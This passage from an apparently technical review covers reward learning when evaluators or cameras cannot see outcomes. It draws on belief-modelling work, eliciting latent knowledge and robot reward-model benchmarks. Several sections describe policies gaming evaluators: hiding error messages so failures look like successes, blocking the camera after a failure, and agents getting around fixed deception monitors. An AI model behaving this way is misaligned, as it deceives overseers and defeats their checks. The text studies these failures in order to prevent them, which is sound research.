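The change must also come from some reward function. Let Γ be the operation that turns rewards for single states into returns for whole sequences, by adding them up with discounting. Its image, im Γ, is the set of returns that can arise in this way. A different return function G̃ then fits the same feedback exactly when

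G̃ = G + G′ + constant, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ.

Lang and colleagues call this intersection the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the feedback determines the return up to a constant, which is enough to find the best policy.

The second condition can remove the ambiguity entirely, because sequences share states. In the NumPy example, a silent log could mean that the assistant stopped after Python or that NumPy installed quietly. But the rewards that make up the return for stopping also occur in sequences with unambiguous logs, such as doing nothing or failing visibly, so feedback on those logs determines that return. If the evaluator's belief about what produced the silent log is also known, her valuation of that log then determines the return for the quiet installation.

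The CUDA example has no such anchor. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant has switched off error messages, and neither kind of success produces any other log. An increase in the reward for one can therefore cancel out a decrease in the reward for the other, so the feedback is compatible with a return function that gives an enormous reward for installing CUDA with error messages switched off. The same is true of the charger if seated and half-inserted plugs appear only in the flush image.

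### Three correct policies out of four

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues gave the learning program the simulated evaluator's true beliefs and compared the result with standard RLHF in four settings, each with a penalty of 1.

| Task and chance of success | Evaluator's belief about the silent log | Standard RLHF | With her beliefs modelled | Truly best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hide errors | Hide errors | Install openly |
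| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Install openly | Stop after driver | Stop after driver |
| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Skip NumPy | Install quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install verbosely | Install quietly | Install quietly |

Standard training failed in all four settings, and modelling the beliefs gave the best policy in three. The theory guarantees only the two NumPy results. Both CUDA settings have the ambiguity described above, so the program could have settled on any return function that fit the feedback. Lang and colleagues attribute its one success there to luck. Modelling the evaluator is not always an improvement. In another of their examples, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than maximising appearance does.

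The program also had her exact beliefs and exact choice probabilities, which nobody would have for a real person, and it had them for only 28 pairs of attempts. Theorem 5.4 limits the harm from small errors in the beliefs. If there is no ambiguity and the assumed belief matrix differs from the true one by a small enough amount ρ, the error in the learned return is at most ρ times the size of G times a factor that depends on B. This also bounds how much worse the resulting policy can be. The factor is large when B is close to leaving an ambiguity, so the guarantee is weakest where a small mistake about her beliefs would matter most.

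### Beliefs about features

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that a person watching a robot thinks in features, such as whether the hand is holding the object, rather than assigning a probability to every possible sequence of states. The true return is the sum of the features an attempt actually has, weighted by how much she values each one, while her feedback is the sum of the features she believes it has, with the same weights. If designers know that she mistook a robot hand in front of the object for a grasp, they can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to the hand's position.

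In one example, an evaluator judges four pieces of program code by their security flaws, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. One piece has a security flaw that she misses, so she believes none of the four has one. Her feedback therefore carries no information about how much she minds security flaws, and a return function that rewards them fits her feedback just as well as the true one. Adding a fifth piece, in which she does notice a security flaw, removes the ambiguity, even though she still misses the flaw in the other piece.

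An evaluator can therefore overlook some failures, as long as she recognises the same kind of failure elsewhere and the designers know which ones she overlooks. For the charger, she might judge some attempts with a transparent socket and others with an ordinary one. This would let the designers learn what she wants, but not whether the plug in an ordinary socket is seated.

Lang and Forré also suggest how to build such a model of beliefs without listing a person's features by hand. A large general-purpose AI model would supply the features from its internal activity. A second version of that model would imitate the evaluator's beliefs, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or because it is an earlier, less capable stage of the same model. The features need not match the evaluator's one for one, as long as a linear map connects them and translates her beliefs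 correctly. Lang and Forré call the imitation step the most speculative part of the proposal, and they have not tested it.

Other follow-up work changes what the evaluator or her assistants see. *RLHS* (2025) argues that the same misalignment arises whenever evaluators are very uncertain, including about what will happen later. It proposes collecting feedback after simulating the consequences. This would help with the charger if the simulation showed the phone failing to charge, but the simulator would first need the information that the pins were outside.

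Li and colleagues object that hand-specified beliefs don't carry over to open-ended tasks for language models. They train a monitor to check the full record of an agent's actions for deception, and a separate model checks what the monitor flags against that record. They keep training the monitor as the agent changes, because agents in their experiments found ways around fixed monitors. This method suits the software assistant, because its command to discard errors is in the record. It would help less with a robot if nothing in its record showed where the pins were.

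### Asking the AI what it knows

The evaluator could also question the AI. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains this idea and its central difficulty using an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI operates the vault's machinery. Its predictor takes the camera images so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search then picks the actions whose predicted video people like best.

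Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But if the predictor can forecast what a tampered camera will show, its internal activity presumably represents the tampering. Christiano and colleagues propose training a *reporter*, an additional part of the network that uses this activity to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They also support having many independent sensors, but don't want safety to depend on adding sensors faster than a powerful AI finds plans that fool them.

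The reporter needs training examples with correct answers, and these can come only from situations that people understand. At least two different reporters would do well on them:

- The *direct translator* converts what the predictor represents about the world into human terms and answers accordingly.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer.

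People judge the training examples correctly, so both reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and there the human simulator repeats the mistake. It would answer yes if asked whether the 2017 robot was holding the object. If some training answers are wrong, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the errors. Finding a training method that reliably produces the direct translator remains an unsolved problem.

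In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for ideas. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes, but it also described counterexamples to all the main families of proposals. These families covered about 90% of the entries.

One family of proposals starts from two worlds with identical video, only one of which has the diamond in place. The human simulator has to give the same answer in both, so a designer might reward reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could earn that reward without being any more truthful, by using the predictor's internal activity as a source of random numbers to pick one of the worlds that a person would consider possible.

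Another family of proposals relies on gradual change. Suppose a thief hides the theft behind a screen that shows a picture of the diamond, and puts the screen up faster on each attempt. Once the screen goes up fast enough to fit between two camera frames, the human simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe", although almost nothing in the room has changed. The direct translator keeps answering "stolen", so a designer could favour it by penalising abrupt changes in the answer. This fails if the predictor stores its knowledge in a form like sentences, where inserting the word "not" barely alters the text but greatly changes the meaning. Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved in 2024.

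Even a perfect direct translator could report only what the predictor represents. The predictor has to account for camera tampering to predict the video from a tampered camera, but it doesn't have to account for a charger's pins to predict the image of a flush charger, because the image is the same wherever the pins are. Training does push the predictor to keep track of the pins if they affect a later image, for instance because the phone's screen lights up when it starts charging. Otherwise, it can predict every frame correctly without representing whether the charger is plugged in.

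## How current robot reward models judge when the outcome is out of view

The robot reward models in use in 2026 work mainly from camera images and a sentence that names the task. RoboReward (Lee and colleagues) receives a video of a whole attempt and grades the outcome from 1 to 5. Robometer receives one or two videos, reduced to eight frames each, and estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame of the first. With two videos, it also picks the better attempt. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares two moments of the same attempt. It receives images of both moments from several cameras, plus images of the start and the goal, and estimates how far the robot moved towards or away from the goal between the two moments. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (2026) adds earlier parts of the attempt to these inputs. General vision-language models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude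 Opus 5.5 can also serve as reward models when prompted with the task and the frames.

None of these models receives force or touch readings. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their model, Robometer, may miss failures caused by contact forces or an unstable grasp until they become visible. The training data don't make up for the missing readings. Most robot recordings show successes, so Lee and colleagues created failures for RoboReward by pairing a successful video with the wrong instruction or by cutting it off early. Either way, the video usually shows that the robot hasn't done the task, so neither method is likely to produce a video of a charger that looks plugged in but isn't.

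### Letting the reward model declare success

Robometer and Robo-Dopamine can also decide when a task is finished, which lets a robot train with little supervision. In one experiment, Robometer supplied the rewards and ended each attempt, so people only had to put the objects back. The policy's success rate rose from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. Robo-Dopamine counts a task as complete once its progress estimate reaches 0.95. Its policies averaged a 95% success rate across eight real tasks, filmed from several angles.

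Tan and colleagues add the progress estimate to the reward through potential-based shaping. With an aliased model, this is safe only if something other than the image determines success. Their success signal comes from the same estimate, so the policy receives the success reward for a charger resting in the slots if the estimate is above 0.95.

They also describe an optional safeguard against inflated scores. The model estimates progress twice, once by comparing the current image with the start (F) and once by comparing it with the goal (B). A large disagreement suggests an unfamiliar situation, so the program gives the new estimate a weight of

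w = exp(−αΔ²), where Δ = |B − F| / ((B + F)/2).

The constant α sets how strict the check is. When w is close to 0, the program keeps the previous progress value. For example, if α is 1 and the two estimates are 0.2 and 0.8, then Δ is 1.2 and w is about 0.24.

A resting charger passes this check. Its image matches the goal image, so both estimates should be close to 1, Δ close to 0 and w close to 1. The check can catch unfamiliar images, but it doesn't catch an aliased failure, which looks exactly like a familiar success.

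### Separate labels for the outcome and the view

To test how a reward model judges an attempt when the camera misses the outcome, researchers need to know both what happened and what the camera showed. RRM-Bench-1K, a benchmark from November 2026, records the two separately. Liang and colleagues, who wrote the survey *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, built the benchmark; a different team built Robometer. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks, with up to three cameras filming each attempt. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures were not staged.

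Annotators went through each attempt frame by frame, using whichever cameras showed the outcome, and marked events such as completed steps, drops and reversals. A program turned these marks into a progress score over time, which falls when the robot undoes something it had achieved. The annotators also rated whether each camera view gave enough evidence to judge the task. They rated 715 views as sufficient, 374 as partial and 28 as insufficient, so 36% of the single views lacked some or all of the necessary evidence. That share depends on where the cameras are mounted on this platform.

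If no camera showed whether a condition held, the annotators left it unresolved, and Liang and colleagues excluded it from the scores. A half-inserted charger, for example, would be excluded if it looked the same as a fully inserted one on every camera. The benchmark therefore covers outcomes that one camera misses and another catches, but it can't measure how models score outcomes that every camera misses.

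Liang and colleagues grouped the difficult cases into four "contrast suites":

- **Action–Effect:** the robot makes the right motion but nothing happens, as when it wipes a table with an empty gripper.
- **Semantic/Ordered Constraint:** the robot handles an object well but puts it in the wrong place, or skips a step that had to come first.
- **Persistence/Reversal:** the robot achieves something and then loses it.
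- **Visibility:** a camera misses some or all of the decisive evidence, usually while another camera records it.

Only the Visibility suite isolates the effect of missing evidence. It compares videos of the same attempt from two cameras, so the observation changes while the state stays the same. In the other three suites, the video usually contains enough evidence to judge the outcome, such as a stain still on the table. A model that scores such a failure highly has misinterpreted that evidence, as Robometer did with the two drawers in *CriticHack*.

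The results support this reading. Liang and colleagues measured how often a failed attempt from the first two suites got a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The rate was 3% for the specialised reward model Flora-Rewarder, 9% for Robometer and 72% for VLAC-8B, another specialised model. No model could have done as well as Flora-Rewarder or Robometer if the videos had lacked evidence of the failures.

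### Scores under full and reduced views

Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators: 19 versions of specialised reward models, seven general vision-language models, and Jev 1.14, a model that chooses among fixed answers. The main test samples one frame per second and checks whether the evaluator's progress estimate moves in the right direction between frames. It leaves out moments when true progress stayed the same.

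Of the remaining 17,381 changes, 90% are rises, so a model could be right 90% of the time by always answering "rising". Liang and colleagues therefore report Macro-F1, which gives rises and falls equal weight. For each direction,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision for falls is the share of predicted falls that really happened, and recall is the share of real falls that the model detected. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Rises are scored the same way, and Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for falls and rises. A model that always answers "rising" has a precision of 0.902 and a recall of 1 for rises, which gives an F1 of 0.948. Its F1 for falls is 0, so its Macro-F1 is 0.474. Half of the 18 specialised models that Liang and colleagues tested with a single camera had a lower Macro-F1.

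The benchmark pairs 347 reduced-view videos with a sufficient view of the same attempt. Macro-F1 was lower with the reduced view for 24 of the 26 models compared, and at least 0.04 lower for 15 of them. The table shows a selection of these models. The general models scored each frame after receiving the whole video.

| Model | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
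| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.582 | 0.527 |
| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.399 | 0.356 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.254 | 0.189 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |

RoboReward's low scores are partly because it was built to grade finished attempts, and its five grades are too coarse to register most changes from one second to the next.

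Most of the drops are modest, but 341 of the 347 reduced views were partial and still showed some of the evidence. The robot's movements can also suggest progress when the object is out of view. However, some of the drop may be due to the second camera having a more awkward angle, rather than to hidden evidence. Macro-F1 also counts an unchanged estimate as a mistake, so a model would lose points for sensibly holding its estimate steady while the outcome was hidden.

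A reduced view can lower the final score of a successful attempt. In one example, the robot opens a drawer, puts a bottle opener inside and closes it. The front camera records every step, but the wrist camera faces the front of the drawer and misses the placement. Claude Opus 5.5's final score was 1.00 with the front camera and 0.04 with the wrist camera. For PRIMO-R1, a specialised model, the scores were 1.00 and 0.33.

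A robot that never opened the drawer could also get a score of 0.04, so the score isn't clear evidence of caution. If the reward were based on the wrist camera's view, a policy would receive almost no reward for doing this task correctly.

### Views that show nothing of the task

In 22 of the videos, the camera shows no evidence about the task. Liang and colleagues queried the general models on these videos in two ways. One was a "pair" query, which contains two frames, one second apart, and asks whether the second is closer to the goal. Six of the seven general models reported progress in 55% to 99% of these queries, and Jev 1.14 did so in 96%. The six models' Macro-F1 was between 0.41 and 0.53, compared with 0.484 for always answering "rising".

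The prompt partly explains this, because it allows only +1 or −1 and tells the model to choose the better-supported answer if the evidence is ambiguous. Progress rose in 182 of the 194 cases, so +1 was also the best guess. A model that could detect a useless view could have given the same answers, so the experiment doesn't show that these models lack that ability. Even so, a training program that made such a query would receive credit for progress that the camera never recorded.

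In a "sequence" query, the model receives the whole video and scores every frame from 0 to 100. The general models then kept their scores nearly constant, raising them in at most 7.2% of cases. Constant scores better reflect what is visible, but they fail the direction test because the task was advancing out of view. Liang and colleagues argue that such views need a separate scoring rule, under which an unchanged score or an abstention would be correct.

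Even a constant score is ambiguous, because a robot that has stopped making progress would also get one. With the queries Liang and colleagues used, none of the 27 evaluators could report that the evidence was insufficient.

### What extra cameras recover

Robo-Dopamine has image slots for three cameras. For the single-camera tests, Liang and colleagues put the same image in all three slots. They then reran the test, filling the remaining slots with images from the other cameras that recorded the attempt, and did something similar for two other models.

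| Model | Macro-F1, one camera | Macro-F1, several cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.384 | 0.483 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-2.0-4B (preview) | 0.483 | 0.569 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.506 | 0.548 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.541 | 0.524 |

SOLE-R1 and all four versions of Robo-Dopamine did better with a reduced view plus views from two other synchronised cameras than with a sufficient view alone. The extra cameras made up for what the first one missed. Flora-Rewarder, which received all the views tiled into one picture, didn't improve.

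Recovered evidence doesn't explain the whole gain from extra views. Repeating one image in slots built for different cameras may have lowered the single-camera scores. GPT-6.1 Sol has no such slots, and its Macro-F1 on pair queries still rose from 0.635 to 0.727 with three views. It also rose by 0.086 on clips where every camera already showed enough evidence, so extra angles seem to help even when nothing decisive is hidden. The model scored 0.048 higher when it saw all three views together than when its answers to each view alone were combined by majority vote.

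The order of the cameras also affects the prediction. Liang and colleagues took 18 clips and changed which camera filled the first slot, while the robot's actions stayed the same. For all seven evaluators in this test, the predicted direction changed more often than when the researchers reran the same input, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

Tan and colleagues had found a similar benefit from extra cameras. Their model sorted 180 real attempts into successes, partial successes and failures, and was right 83.9% of the time with one camera and 92.8% with several. They attribute the difference to blocked views, such as a hand covering the block it is stacking.

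### Lost achievements and the clock

A reward model may also keep giving credit for progress the robot has since undone. In one video, the robot puts books on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, returning the true progress to zero. Liang and colleagues plotted nine models' scores for this video. Five models' scores dropped to 0.05 or below when the shelf fell, but the scores from PRIMO-R1 and VLAC-Cut, another specialised model, ended higher than before.

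Progress fell 1,702 times in the benchmark, and 66 of those falls came from the robot losing something it had already achieved. An 8-billion-parameter preview of Robo-Dopamine's second version detected 68% of the 66, Robometer 55%, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. A model that often predicts falls will detect some by chance, but the Robo-Dopamine preview predicted a fall about 33% of the time overall and Robometer about 15%, so both responded to the losses themselves. The 66 falls come from only seven attempts, so the percentages could be quite different in a larger sample.

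Researchers often evaluate reward models with value-order correlation (VOC), which can't reveal this problem. VOC measures how closely a model's scores follow elapsed time in videos of successful attempts, where later frames are usually closer to completion. A program that ignores the video and reports the elapsed time would get a perfect VOC of 1, so a high VOC doesn't show that a model can recognise failure, or even that it uses the video.

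| Model | VOC | F1 for falls |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.354 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.214 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.072 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.272 |
| Robo-Dopamine-GRM-3B | 0.324 | 0.202 |

Robometer's scores followed elapsed time more closely than true progress in 75% of the 131 attempts where progress fell at some point or the robot never finished the task, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Training labels based on a frame's position in the video probably encourage this. It is especially risky when the outcome is hidden, because elapsed time may be one of the few cues left, and by the end of an attempt it suggests success.

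Models with this weakness can still be useful for choosing among finished attempts. When Liang and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts with the highest final Robometer scores, every one was fully complete. RoboReward's top 10% was 93% complete, compared with 47% for a random selection. But the outcome of every attempt in this test was visible to at least one camera.

### What an honest answer would look like

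A charger that looks flush may be seated or half-inserted, and a reward model could accurately represent this ambiguity in at least three ways. One is to give an interval from the lowest to the highest true reward among the states that fit the image. The interval is 0 to 1 for the flush-looking charger and just 0 for a visible miss. It doesn't depend on how common each outcome is, but it can be too wide to be very useful.

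A calibrated probability, such as the 0.9 from the earlier calculations, is more informative, but it is no longer calibrated once training changes how often each outcome occurs.

The third option is to abstain, which means reporting that the evidence is insufficient. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what mistakes cost. Suppose that accepting a failed attempt costs 10, rejecting a successful one costs 1, and checking by hand costs 0.5. If the probability of success is 0.9, the average costs are:

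- accept: 0.1 × 10 = 1
- reject: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- check: 0.5

Checking has the lowest expected loss, so the model should abstain. If the probability of success were 0.99, accepting would have an expected loss of only 0.1, which is lower than that of checking. A model trained almost entirely on successes could reach 0.99 without any evidence about the pins, and would then skip the check when it was needed.

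Some models already produce part of what these answers require. Robometer predicts a probability for each of ten progress levels but reports only the average level, which hides how spread out the probabilities are. Liang and colleagues, who built the benchmark, point to WARP-RM, which predicts a distribution over progress, and RARM, which gives less weight to uncertain matches with a reference video. They write that nobody has tested whether either model's confidence depends on what the camera shows.

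### ProgressLM's "unanswerable" response

The closest existing model to one that abstains is described by Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ProgressLM*.

Zhang and colleagues tested a model that receives a demonstration of a task, as images or text, and a single image of the current situation. The model then estimates the percentage completed or answers "N/A". They used 3,325 images from 240 robot recordings and made some cases unanswerable by altering the demonstration or the image so that the two no longer matched.

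Most general models gave a number even in the unanswerable cases, while ProgressLM consistently identified them. A model can also refuse too often, so Zhang and colleagues counted refusals in cases with a valid answer. With image demonstrations, the version of ProgressLM trained with reinforcement learning wrongly refused 8.5% of the time, compared with 37.1% for InternVL-3.5-38B, a general model that was also fairly good at identifying unanswerable cases.

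But an image can match the demonstration without showing whether the task succeeded. A resting charger matches the last image of a successful demonstration, so nothing would prompt ProgressLM to answer "N/A". It may also refuse when the evidence is visible. Its wrong refusals rose from 0.1% when the image had the same camera angle as the demonstration to 11.7% when the angle was different. Some of those refusals may have been reasonable, if the second angle hid something important, but the test counts them all as errors.

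### Using an abstention in training

When a reward model declines to score an attempt, the training program must still decide how to treat it, and a careless decision can teach the robot to hide its failures. Suppose the reward is 1 for a visible success, 0 for a visible failure, and u when the model abstains. The robot succeeds 60% of the time and can block the camera with its arm.

If the reward for a blocked view, u, is 0.5, a robot that always blocks the camera earns less than the 0.6 it would average by working in view. But if it blocks the camera only after a failure, it averages 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. Hiding failures increases the average reward whenever u is above 0, the reward for a visible failure.

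Leaving these attempts out of the training data doesn't avoid the problem. Many algorithms subtract the average reward, here 0.6, so a visible success counts as +0.4 and a visible failure as −0.6. An omitted attempt counts as 0, as if it had earned the average, so the robot would still do better to hide a failure than to show it.

Setting u to 0 removes this incentive but penalises successes that happen out of view. The robot might leave a drawer open so the camera can show its contents, even if the task was to close it. For the charger, where every success ends in the same ambiguous image, all attempts would earn 0 and the robot would learn nothing.

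A better rule is to check some of the unscored attempts at random. If the program checks each one with probability p, it can pay R/p when it checks, where R is the true reward, and 0 when it doesn't. The average payment is

p × (R/p) + (1 − p) × 0 = R,

so hiding an outcome neither gains nor loses anything on average. With p = 0.1, one in ten hidden successes earns 10 and the rest earn 0, while hidden failures always earn 0. The drawback is that such uneven rewards make learning slower and less stable. The checks also have to be reliable, and the robot mustn't be able to predict them.

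The rule applies only when the reward model abstains, and a model that treats the flush image as proof of success never abstains. Liang and colleagues suggest training models with missing views and varying sets of cameras, and their labels for each view could provide the examples. But nothing in the charger image shows that anything is missing, so the labeler has to know that the pins matter and that the camera can't show them.

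## When the history of observations separates look-alike states

Information that is missing from the current image may appear in earlier ones. AliasBench, the set of 12 simulated tasks introduced with *IntentVLA*, includes a task in which a robot moves bread from a plate to a skillet and back. While the gripper holds the bread, the image is nearly the same before and after cooking. A recording of the attempt shows whether the bread has been in the skillet, so a reward model that receives the recording can score the two moments differently.

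For the phone charger, a recording may add nothing to the final image. Suppose outlets differ in tightness and the robot always makes the same push, which seats the charger in nine outlets out of ten. If the charger's body and the gripper hide the contact throughout, the camera may record the same images from start to finish whether the pins went in or stopped short.

### What the past has to add

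For robots that imitate an expert, *DSSP* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines aliasing as history-resolvable if the whole history gives a different prediction of the expert's next action than the current observation alone, for histories that occur with positive probability. History may not help even when states are aliased, because both states may call for the same action or the expert may rely on something that nobody recorded.

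Their definition concerns actions. To adapt it to reward models, replace the expert's action with the true reward. Let Oₜ be the current observation, Hₜ the history up to and including it, and Rₜ the true reward. Reward aliasing is then history-resolvable when

P(Rₜ | Hₜ) ≠ P(Rₜ | Oₜ)

for histories that occur with positive probability. An equivalent condition is I(Rₜ; Hₜ | Oₜ) > 0, where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much the history reveals about the reward beyond what the current observation reveals.

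For a model trained with squared error, the benefit has an exact size:

E[Var(R | O)] = E[Var(R | H)] + E[(E[R | H] − E[R | O])²]

The left side is the smallest average error any model can achieve using only the current observation. The first term on the right is the smallest average error any model can achieve using the history. The last term is the difference between the two. It can't be negative, so an ideal model never does worse with more history.

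Suppose the true reward is 1 for cooked bread and 0 for uncooked bread, and both are equally common when the gripper holds bread. The smallest possible error is 0.25 when predicting from the image and 0 when predicting from a clear recording. For the charger that receives the same push every time, the smallest error is 0.09 with either the last image or the full recording.

### Turning a history into a belief

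A robot doesn't have to store every past image. It can keep a belief b, a probability for each state, and update it after each action a and new observation o′:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o′ | s′) Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum runs over all states s. T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a changes state s into s′, and O(o′ | s′) is the probability of the new observation o′ in state s′. The sign ∝ means the results still need scaling to add up to 1.

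Suppose smoke partly blocks the view of the skillet. A program reports bread in the skillet in 90% of the attempts in which bread has been there, and in 5% of the others. Before the report, the belief that the bread is cooked is 0.5. After it, Bayes' rule gives

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 0.95.

The next image, which shows bread in the gripper, is equally likely for cooked and uncooked bread, so the belief stays at 0.95. A model with only that image would have a belief of 0.5. Without a report, the belief falls to about 0.10. Scoring the bread by these beliefs reduces the average squared error from 0.25 to about 0.07. For the charger, every image is equally likely in both cases, so the belief stays at 0.9.

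As in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, the reward can then be the expected one under the belief:

ρ(b) = Σ b(s) R(s).

This reward is well defined even though the robot never learns the state, because the history determines the belief and the belief determines the number. If the beliefs are correct, the average of ρ over many attempts also equals the average true reward, whatever the policy:

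E[ρ(bₜ)] = E[ E[R(sₜ) | hₜ] ] = E[R(sₜ)]

Replacing the true reward with ρ therefore leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For the charger, though, no one can tell from a reward of 0.9 which attempts failed.

Beliefs can also avoid a weakness of single-image scores, their dependence on the policy that collected the data. The probability of a history depends on how the state changes, what the sensors record in each state, and how the policy picks actions. If the policy uses only the recorded history, its contribution is the same for every sequence of states that could have produced that history. It therefore cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one, and the belief depends only on the world and the sensors.

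The robot's motor commands distinguish inserting the charger carefully from just resting it in the slots, so a reward based on accurate beliefs about the charger's state favours careful insertion. But a learned model approximates those beliefs only for histories like the ones in its training data. If nobody has recorded attempts that left the charger resting in the slots and tested whether it was plugged in, nothing in the training data teaches the model to score those attempts low.

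### How much of the past is enough?

Most experiments on this question test policies, not reward models. On AliasBench, *IntentVLA* compares policies that received different parts of the past:

| Input to the policy | Average success |
|---|---|
| Current frame only | 9.0% |
| Last 4 frames as well | 10.4% |
| 4 frames spread over the last 16 | 28.1% |
| IntentVLA, with a separate network for recent frames | 45.8% |

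The second and third policies received the same number of past frames, so the gain between them came from using frames from further back. MemoryVLA, a policy that stores compressed memories, reached only 14.9%. It saves space by averaging memories that look alike, which may erase the difference these tasks require.

History doesn't help on every task. In another simulated benchmark, IntentVLA put a spoon on a towel in 70.8% of attempts, while a frame-only policy succeeded in 83.0%. The current frame already shows nearly everything that matters in this task, and the extra input may draw attention away from the small spoon.

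Guan and colleagues found that the type of network also matters. They compared two history encoders, a transformer and a recurrent network called Mamba, on six long simulated tasks. Using the full history instead of ten past steps raised Mamba's success rate from 53.0% to 71.3% but lowered the transformer's from 68.0% to 66.0%. More history can therefore hurt a trained model, even though it can't hurt an ideal one. On a real robot that had to tap a target exactly three times, their full-history policy succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 15% for a policy without long memory.

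In a long task, the event that separates look-alike states may be too old to fall within a fixed window of recent observations. In *Remember What Changes the Odds*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built a simulated task in which the robot has the same view before an attempt, after a failure and after a success. A policy given the last 36 observations completed 60% of six-part tasks and none of the ten-part ones. Their alternative stores an event only if it changes the estimated chance of eventual success by at least a set threshold. It completed 88% of the ten-part tasks, but only 1.7% when they removed its records of failures.

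Such a memory can stay small. If the success probabilities are exact, the expected number of changes of size δ or more is at most 1/(4δ²), however long the task is. For δ = 0.2, that is at most about six events. However, the program that selected events in this test learned from exact success probabilities, which a real robot wouldn't have. If a failure leaves every sensor reading unchanged, the estimate doesn't change either, and the memory stores nothing.

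The closest comparison for a reward model comes from the recurrent progress model that Wang and colleagues published in October 2026. It keeps eight memory slots for each camera and updates them with every frame. They compared it on parcel handling with versions that received four frames spread over 0.1, 1 or 3 seconds. The average error in estimated progress was 0.0149, 0.0120 and 0.0114 for the three windows, and 0.0110 for the recurrent memory. Lengthening the window reduced the error more than switching to recurrence did. The test attempts contained almost no mistakes, so the comparison provides little evidence on whether memory helps a model follow errors and recoveries.

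### Learning from video without learning the clock

A model that receives a sequence of frames can count them and report elapsed time as progress, which a single-frame model usually can't do. This risk shaped the model that *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained on robot demonstrations. The model receives an instruction and all frames up to the present. Its progress labels follow frame position (t/T), as Robometer's do, and are 0 if the instruction belongs to a different task.

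The network needs some information about the order of the frames, for example to tell pushing from pulling. But if every frame carried its position number, the network could estimate t/T from the number and ignore the image. Zhang and colleagues therefore mark only the first frame. They also trained a version with all positions marked:

| Position information | Match with time order in new demonstrations | Ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts |
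|---|---|---|
| First frame only | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |

Both columns are rank correlations, where 1 is perfect. Numbering every frame improved the correlation on successful demonstrations but worsened it on a policy's own attempts, so a designer who tested only on demonstrations would have chosen the worse model.

Like Robometer, the model trains on partly reversed videos, which weakens the link between time and progress. Each of these videos plays forward to a random frame, then backward through some of the preceding frames while the progress labels fall, so a robot that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it. Without these videos, the correlation for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.56.

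The reversal can create conflicting labels in tasks where an object is moved and then returned. When a video of the bread moving from plate to skillet is played backwards from the skillet, the bread returns to the plate as it does at the end of a successful attempt, but the labels fall towards 0 instead of rising towards 1. The training data then contain almost the same sequence with opposite labels, and squared error pulls the model towards their average. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some reversed videos are physically implausible, and argue that this does no harm because such sequences won't occur in use. That argument doesn't apply to the bread task, where a successful attempt includes almost the same sequence as the reversed video.

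On five real tasks, an hour of training with this model raised average success from 12% to 68%. The model guided the training, but a person still decided when the robot had succeeded and then triggered a bonus. Zhang and colleagues didn't test a version limited to single frames, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from history.

### Four insertions in a row

*Robo-Dopamine 2.0* tests this more directly by comparing versions of one kind of reward model with and without history. The version with history receives small grids of frames from before and between the two moments it compares. A real robot had to place a block with four holes onto four pegs four times in a row, so the same views recur at different stages of the task.

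The experiment also varied whether the training data included edited images of failures and of harmless changes, such as a different background. The last column gives the average success on three simulated tasks.

| Edited images | History | Real insertions | Trials with all four | Simulated tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 46 of 80 | 7 of 20 | 72.2% |
| No | Yes | 67 of 80 | 13 of 20 | 75.1% |
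| Yes | No | 50 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 80.6% |
| Yes | Yes | 71 of 80 | 15 of 20 | 86.8% |

Using the history of observations added 21 insertions, with or without the edited images. In the simulated tasks, which don't repeat a step in this way, history helped less than the edited images did. A policy trained without any learned score completed 48 insertions, so the score without history didn't help on the task with the repeated step.

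The 80 insertions come from only 20 trials per condition, but the difference is large. The experiment shows that history makes a progress score a better guide when views repeat. It doesn't test whether history can reveal that an insertion failed out of sight, because the robot received a separate reward after each successful insertion.

### Writing down what has happened

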